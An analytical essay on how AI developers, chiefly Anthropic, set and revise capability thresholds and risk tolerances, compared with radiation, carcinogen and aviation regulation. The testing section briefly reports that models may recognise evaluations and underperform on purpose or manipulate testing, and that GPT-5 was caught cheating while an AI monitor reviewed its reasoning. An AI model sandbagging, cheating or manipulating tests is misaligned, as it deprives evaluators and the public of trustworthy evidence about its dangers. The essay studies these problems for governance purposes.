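Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was well below the threshold or else act as though it had crossed. This mattered for Opus 4, because probably no one could have proved that the model was dangerous. Under that rule, doubt leads to more protection, but some harmless models will get expensive safeguards.

A company that only says it cannot rule out a danger also has little evidence to convince others. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help build agreement about AI risks. In February 2026, it wrote that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action.

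Developers have not always treated a threshold as crossed when they were in doubt. The same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one a crossing would have required.

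Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. It does not specify in advance which tests will decide this, because the company says it cannot yet do so. A test fixed in advance can turn out to be useless, as happened with the unreachable cut-off of 5. But if a developer chooses its standard of evidence after seeing the results, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed the threshold.

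### When no success proves little

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and a tester tries it 20 times. The chance of seeing no success at all is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts. In more than a third of tests with 20 attempts, every attempt would fail and the model would look incapable. The tester would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%. Small animal studies can miss uncommon toxic effects for the same reason.

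An attacker who can also try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, but the extra attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. On one set of biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which answer was best. That argument is reasonable for biology, where checking an answer may take months in a laboratory, but poor for computer attacks, where the attacker often finds out immediately whether an attempt worked.

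Toxicologists reduced the problem by basing limits on the cautious end of a confidence interval, and AI testers could do the same. If a model had no successes in 20 attempts, they would report that its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no successes in 59 attempts, the figure would be 5%. As in toxicology, this would reward more thorough testing.

More attempts don't help if the tester gets less out of the model than an attacker would. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

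A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* says this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it also caught many cases of cheating. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", in which case a low score would be weaker evidence of safety.

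### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative once most new models pass it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions with images, so Opus 4's higher score added little information. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. When a model passes all of these tests, the developer loses the quickest and easiest way to show that it can't help make a weapon, though passing them doesn't prove that it can.

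METR has the same problem with software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of the interval to the top.

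For the November update, METR added harder tasks, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. Such tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR also added tasks with no answer key, which are common in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI research still needs human judgment. However, people had to assess the models' work, which is slower and harder to standardise than automatic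 marking.

Even the time horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better for measuring how fast models are improving than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold.

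Tests can also exaggerate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, extrapolated from test scores with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, so a high score may justify stronger safeguards without proving that the danger is already present.

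Anthropic's current threshold for automated research avoids some of these problems by looking at results. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. According to Newsroom America, METR found in November 2026 that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That does not establish a crossing, because Anthropic requires progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace without much help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster.

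### The cost of declaring a crossing

Whoever decides that a model has crossed a threshold also commits the company to burdensome requirements. In 2025 Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. The systems that monitor conversations use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. If the required security was not ready, Anthropic's policy required it to pause training of models as capable as the one that had crossed. These burdens give executives a reason to interpret ambiguous results as showing no crossing. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement add to this bias, because a developer that waits for proof of a crossing will treat missing evidence as a sign that the model has not crossed.

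Anthropic accepted the cost of safeguards for Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. This seems to contradict the pattern, but the company had started building the safeguards months earlier and had already paid for much of the work by May 2025. A company's judgment would be under more pressure if it were not ready for a model to cross a threshold. At the time, Anthropic had not defined the safeguards it would need if a model could substantially help a state weapons programme. It found that Opus 4 was well short of that threshold. The tests supported this finding and nobody has shown it to be wrong, but the company would have found the opposite result much harder to accept.

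Companies may sometimes be tempted to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because announcing a dangerous ability also advertises a powerful model. To reduce what companies lose by declaring a crossing, gentic.news suggests intermediate warning levels, so that weaker evidence would trigger a smaller response earlier. Preparing safeguards in advance has a similar effect, because a company that has already built them loses less by admitting that it can't rule out a crossing.

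## How much risk is called acceptable

Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons does not specify how likely an attacker must be to succeed. Regulators of radiation and cancer-causing chemicals have long had to supply numbers of this kind. They usually assume that every dose adds some risk, so they have no harmless dose to divide by an uncertainty factor. They must either ban the hazard or decide how much extra risk to accept.

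### Radiation without a safe dose

For radiation, this assumption takes the form of the linear no-threshold model:

added risk of cancer = slope × dose

Half the dose brings half the added risk, and only a dose of zero brings none. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports an estimate by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that fixes the slope. An extra 100 millirem (mrem) every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The same slope gives the risk from smaller doses:

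| Extra dose every year | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer | Role in US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mrem | 1 in 9,500 | Current objective for reactor wastewater |
| 25 mrem | 1 in 1,100 | Proposed level below which operators need do nothing more |
| 100 mrem | 1 in 290 | Limit for members of the public |

For comparison, a flight across the United States gives a passenger about 3.5 mrem, and the average American receives about 620 mrem a year from natural and human-made sources.

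Nobody disputes that high doses cause cancer. At low doses, the few extra cancers that the model predicts are hard to pick out among the many that occur anyway, as Weinberg illustrated with his eight billion mice. Critics of the model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage, so low doses may do less harm than it predicts, or none. Its defenders point to studies of nuclear workers. The largest recent one, led by the epidemiologist David Richardson and published in 2023, followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. The rate of death from solid cancers rose by about half for every 100,000 mrem of accumulated dose, and the increase per mrem was, if anything, larger among workers who had received less than a tenth of that. This result is hard to reconcile with a safe threshold of several thousand mrem, but it can't rule out one at the few mrem a year that a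 plant's neighbours receive.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called the model "flawed" and told the NRC to consider specific radiation limits instead. The NRC kept the model, saying it had no "consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative". In the summer of 2026 it proposed dropping a different rule, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are under the limit. According to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), this principle has been in force for 50 years and other countries have adopted it.

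Under the proposal, an operator would not have to reduce a public dose below 25 mrem a year. Between 25 and 100 mrem, the operator could weigh the cost of a reduction against the benefit. Doses above 100 mrem would remain illegal. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that operators had been driving doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, pointed out that public doses are now well below 25 mrem and doubted that they would stay there without the rule. The NRC expects the industry to save $9.53 million a year, which is very little compared with the more than $30 billion that a single plant can cost.

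The NRC has therefore kept its estimate of the harm and proposed tolerating more risk. By its own estimate of how risk rises with dose, operators could leave a neighbour with a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,100 without checking whether a cheap measure would reduce it. The NRC would be raising its tolerance openly rather than letting it drift, because it has published both the cancer risk and the expected saving, and the public can dispute the trade-off. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the NRC was still preparing the change in late August.

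### One in a million

The best-known risk tolerance comes from the regulation of meat. A 1958 American law banned food additives that cause cancer in animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to livestock, if inspectors found no residue in the meat. But chemists kept improving their instruments, so a residue that was undetectable one year could be illegal the next. The FDA therefore needed to decide how small a residue had to be to ignore.

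Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had suggested a way to do this in 1961. They proposed treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety", a level they acknowledged was arbitrary. To find the matching dose, they began with the highest risk that an animal experiment could have missed. If none of 100 animals developed a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. They assumed that risk falls slowly as the dose falls, along a fixed curve. On that curve, an assessor has to divide the dose by about 8,000 to get from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million.

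In 1973 the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure of one in 100 million over a lifetime, but in 1977 it settled on one in a million because it had decided that the stricter figure would restrict useful drugs for little gain in health. The dose that a given risk tolerance permits also depends on the shape of the assumed curve. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, a risk of one in a million requires dividing the dose by about 1,100, and making the tolerance 100 times looser raises the permitted dose only sevenfold. On a straight line like the one for radiation, the same change would raise it a hundredfold.

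In 1991 the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced this history in a conference paper, *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*. She argued that the FDA had meant one in a million as a level at which risk was "essentially zero" and needed no further attention. Other agencies then began to treat it as the most risk anyone should have to bear, especially when deciding how thoroughly to clean up hazardous waste sites. Kelly found no scientific, social or economic basis for using it that way.

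On her account, the number stayed the same but its use changed, from a level below which regulators could stop worrying to a level above which they had to act. But regulators were less strict in practice than her title suggests. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules for contaminated sites accept lifetime risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Radiation rules are looser still. Using the NRC's estimate of risk per unit of dose, a lifetime risk of one in a million corresponds to about 0.03 mrem a year, and the legal limit for the public is 3,500 times that.

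### The benzene ruling

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many lives this would save. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly meet.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, since people accept risks such as driving every day. OSHA therefore had to show that the existing exposure posed a significant risk before it could tighten a limit. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, however, a reasonable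 person might well consider that risk significant.

The risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to OSHA to decide how large a risk must be to count as significant. He added that the requirement to show significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless adopted a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime as its benchmark. Stevens had picked that figure because it was plainly large enough to count, so it gives no reason to think that 1 in 2,000 is too small to be significant. NIOSH advises employers to reduce exposures that cause more than one extra cancer in 10,000 workers.

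Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, because the evidence on many carcinogens is too limited to support such an estimate. OSHA eventually produced one for benzene, calculating in 1987 that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would kill 95 workers in 1,000, and that exposure to 1 part per million would kill 10. It then reissued the limit of 1 part per million, nine years after its first attempt. The remaining risk was ten times the benchmark, but OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower.

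Nuclear workers fall under separate NRC rules, which allow them up to 5,000 mrem a year. Richardson told Pappas that someone who received that dose every year would have a 20% higher lifetime risk of cancer, or 200 in 1,000, although his figure includes nonfatal cancers and OSHA's benchmark covers only deaths.

### Why tolerances are hard to compare

Other industries also publish risk tolerances. Most of the figures below come from the survey by Koessler and colleagues. The first row gives long-standing guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

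| Field | Tolerance | Unit | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per year | Death of an individual worker |
| British nuclear plants | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per plant, per year | Death of a member of the public |
| US aircraft | At most 1 in a billion | Per hour of flight | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing |

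The limit for aircraft looks a million times stricter than the one for British workers, but it covers an hour instead of a year and applies to each kind of failure separately. Certification guidance has traditionally assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Together they would be allowed to happen once in 10 million hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would then face this risk:

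800 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 12,500 a year

That is about 12 times stricter than the British limit for workers, and it leaves out accidents caused by pilots' mistakes.

"One in a million" can also refer to different periods of time. The FDA's figure covers a lifetime and the British one covers a year, so over 70 years the British figure allows about 70 times as much risk. Limits also differ in which dangers they cover. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but the total permitted risk rose only from about 90 to 100 in a million.

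Some differences are too large for units to explain easily. Under British guidance on transporting dangerous substances, a probability of one in a million a year is acceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under Swiss guidance for fixed installations and tunnels, the acceptable probability is one in 100 billion. The two cover different activities, but the British figure is 100,000 times higher.

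Regulators mainly choose such numbers by looking at the risks people already take, weighing costs against benefits, or copying another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most had copied, which helps explain why one in a million turns up so often. Shipping regulators, however, tried to weigh costs and benefits. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

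Many regulators also use two lines instead of one. Above the upper line a risk is forbidden, and below the lower one the operator doesn't have to reduce it. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The NRC's proposal has a similar three-part structure but requires much less of the operator in the middle zone.

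### What AI developers say they will accept

A company that releases an AI model also accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. Koessler and colleagues want developers and governments to set a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm may be. A developer would then trace how a model could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold by estimating the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Developers who skip these steps tend to ask whether a model could contribute to a disaster and neglect how likely the disaster is, which can make a capability threshold needlessly strict.

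Risk thresholds would also let a company compare cyberattacks and pandemics by expected deaths, and so see whether it was spending heavily on a small danger and neglecting a larger one. Setting the number in advance would make it harder to loosen the standard of acceptable risk once a model is ready for release. But Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They would use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, alongside other considerations such as expert judgment. Crossing a threshold might trigger a report to the board or extra tests instead of an automatic halt.

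*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) tries to draft thresholds that governments could use. It recommends "good, not perfect" limits with a generous safety margin. For example, the developer of a model that anyone can download and modify can't recall it or rely on its safeguards, so the paper suggests a limit for such models about halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also recommends more testing whenever the confidence interval around a measured effect overlaps the limit. By that standard, Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 would have needed many more volunteers.

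They recommend drawing the limit for weapons of mass destruction at a model that is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. They define "substantial" as more than merely detectable, which leaves a wide range. One of their sample thresholds is AI development accelerating by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. They left both values for others to fill in, including z, the risk tolerance, which is the hardest part to agree on.

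The European Union has asked AI developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. Companies that sign must justify their criteria and include a safety margin. They must describe levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities and may add estimates of probability, but the Code sets no maximum probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the Code also asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

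### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and drew the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They then combined the scores, weighting each criterion by importance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

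Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

Several companies described the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta listed outcomes such as widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". None of the twelve combined a severity with a probability, so a promise to prevent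 100 deaths could mean accepting a 1% chance of them each year or a one-in-a-million chance. None described a process for choosing how much risk to accept, and almost none mentioned consulting outsiders about it.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. Reviewers had to judge whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" met a criterion, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the reviewers scored. These problems don't affect the main finding about risk tolerance, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

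### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that an AI model helps someone carry out a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose also that 50 groups try each year, and that without the model each has a one in a million chance of success. All these figures are invented. The risk without the model is:

50 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 20,000 a year

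If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by *m*, the risk it adds must stay within the tolerance:

50 × 1/1,000,000 × (*m* − 1) ≤ 1/10,000

*m* ≤ 3

The model may at most triple an attacker's chance of success, and the developer could use that as its capability threshold. Now suppose that each group's chance without the model is really 1 in 100,000:

50 × 1/100,000 × (*m* − 1) ≤ 1/10,000

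*m* ≤ 1.2

The government is just as cautious as before, but a model that doubles an attacker's chances is now far over the limit instead of comfortably within it. This is why Koessler and colleagues want developers to state added risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 times for the planning trial can also be right only for some baselines. That cut-off applied to scores on written plans, which may not rise in proportion to the chance of a successful attack.

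The number of attackers also matters. Under the first baseline, a model that encouraged another 50 groups to try could multiply each group's chance by no more than 1.5. A test that only compares how well volunteers perform would miss this effect.

### Unreliable estimates and pressure to report low ones

Nobody knows the baseline to within a factor of ten. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to count, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know most about their models, and intelligence agencies, which know most about the attackers. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who found weaknesses in every available kind of evidence. Test scores show that a model has an ability but not how often someone will use it to do harm. Incident reports rarely record whether AI played a part. Experts need data to calibrate their judgment. The baseline is also getting harder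 to measure, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that investigators cannot see, and it may soon be hard to find attacks made without AI to compare against.

Researchers are developing two main ways to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks. The first breaks an attack scenario into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing each step and the damage they would do. Experts estimate how an AI model changes each quantity, and a computer simulation combines their estimates. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on other events, and can include the victim's defences. The diagram shows these dependencies more clearly but needs many more estimates, and the standard version can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

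Most current models assume that the quantities they combine are independent, which can greatly distort the result. Suppose an attack has five steps and an average group has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. But a group skilled enough to complete the first step is probably better than average at the rest. If its chance at each later step is 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 160, more than 600 times higher, even though the average chance at each step is still 10%.

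This much uncertainty lets a company choose the estimate that suits it. In the invented example, a developer whose model doubles an attacker's chances could stay within the tolerance by assuming the lower baseline, and no outsider could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues recognise that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to estimate low. Their remedies include having regulators make their own estimates and having different assessors estimate the risk at each stage, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them can steer the final result. Splitting the assessment makes manipulation harder, but someone then has to combine the separate estimates, and the assessors may not have considered how one stage affects the next.

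These are good reasons not to let a single estimate decide whether a company may release a model, but weaker reasons for not stating how much risk is tolerable. A company that writes "meaningful" or "significant" into its threshold is just as uncertain about attackers, and it also conceals how much risk it is willing to impose. Engineers had similar trouble verifying their estimates of reactor accidents, but because they wrote the calculation down, critics could see which assumptions to challenge.

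### Baselines that rise with each release

Developers often consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the baselines vary widely. They include human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

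Several frameworks compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. This has some logic, since withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to take competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

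The trouble, as the Frontier Model Forum warned, is that small increases accumulate. Take the first baseline from the invented example, a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, and suppose that each new model raises it by 20% compared with the best model already available. The first release adds only 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the tolerance. After ten releases the yearly risk has grown sixfold:

1/20,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,200

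Together, the ten models have added more than two and a half times the tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000, but even the tenth alone added only about half the tolerated risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers compare this gradual increase to slowly boiling a frog, and Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope".

European transport regulation has a similar-sounding principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls. But new AI models are often released while older ones remain available, and an attacker can use whichever is most helpful.

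A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, prevents this creep but would burden developers, since a company could fail the test because of abilities that its competitors already sell. Raman and colleagues offer a partial answer. Competitors need not treat a model's risk as permanent if the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can still withdraw the model. That is impossible once people have downloaded it. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger in baselines that include models competitors are expected to release, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that others will do the same.

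Experts tend to favour having someone outside the companies set the limits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about limits set by a third party that would halt a model's development or release if it crossed them. Between 51 and 78% agreed that such limits would reduce risk, depending on the kind of harm, and 97% thought them technically feasible. But the question assumed competent regulators and good execution, and only 8% of the experts worked in industry.

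Even with a fixed baseline and honest estimates, the total risk allowed depends on whether a tolerance applies to one model, one company or all companies together. If twelve developers each added a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 830 a year. No developer can control that total by limiting only its own models.

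## How AI thresholds have been revised

Companies that set their own limits can also change them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision is not necessarily a fault, since limits left unchanged can become outdated, as America's workplace limits have. But outsiders have to work out whether the company is responding to new knowledge about a danger or weakening a rule that has become expensive to follow.

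Four questions help to separate learning from drift, which has neither new evidence nor an openly stated change of values behind it:

- Did new evidence about harm prompt the change?
- Did the company make the change before the limit began to bind, meaning before a model came close enough to make it costly?
- Did the company keep the old text available and explain the difference?
- Over many revisions, do most changes lower the company's costs?

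Whether a change counts as drift depends on the evidence and explanation for it. Its timing and direction can only raise or lower suspicion, because a company may have a good reason to loosen a rule the week before it applies.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each level of capability had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

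A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold scale-up, as the policy required. In October 2024 it loosened both of the rules it had just failed to keep, extending the deadline to six months and dropping the sixfold buffer. It explained, plausibly, that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence.

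The same revision demoted the threshold for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching it would now prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. The promise would have required Anthropic to have defined its ASL-4 tests two months later, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

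Eight days before activating those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument may be right, but it rests on no new finding, so Anthropic could have made it when it first wrote the standard.

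### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole document. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Commitment removed |
| Competitors | Strong safeguards by default, which Anthropic could lower if rivals lacked them | Existing safeguards by default, with stronger ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
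| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Separate thresholds for automating an entry-level researcher's work and for dramatically faster progress | One threshold, for dramatically faster progress |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also assess overall risk and cover some unreleased models |

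*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause on competitors widened over the years. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it would then also press the US government to act. Under the 2026 rewrite, competitors' behaviour determines whether Anthropic adds safeguards rather than whether it may remove them.

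Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged its top security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher levels weakly enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

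Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because of the burdens that would follow.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let its commitment look firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The criticism and the reply are both fair. When a company can withdraw a promise at any time, only the embarrassment of doing so holds the company to it, and that deterrent is weaker once the company has withdrawn the promise.

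Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think an actual pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments, whereas a report that calls the risk too high while defending a release will get less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

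But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, it had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because it is honest, and they stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. This defence works only if the old promise was unlikely to hold when seriously tested. If so, the public had relied on it for more than two years without knowing that.

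Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals, and has said it will strive not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Few other safety thresholds come with a written safeguard against drift. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. In July 2026 Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports, but it also stopped promising a fully unredacted copy to all staff with regular clearance. It must now give one to at least 200 employees.

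### The moving threshold for AI research

The February rewrite removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The announcement did not discuss the removal. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The practical loss was small because the new Risk Reports cover the same subject, but the timing was worse than for any other change in the rewrite.

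The threshold that remained was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the speed of progress itself. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to reach, since twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year:

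Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

Year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

Under the July version, Anthropic would also not count the threshold as crossed if AI systems doing research only kept progress at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI would be responsible for much of the progress in that case, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. Progress must therefore double in speed and also seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

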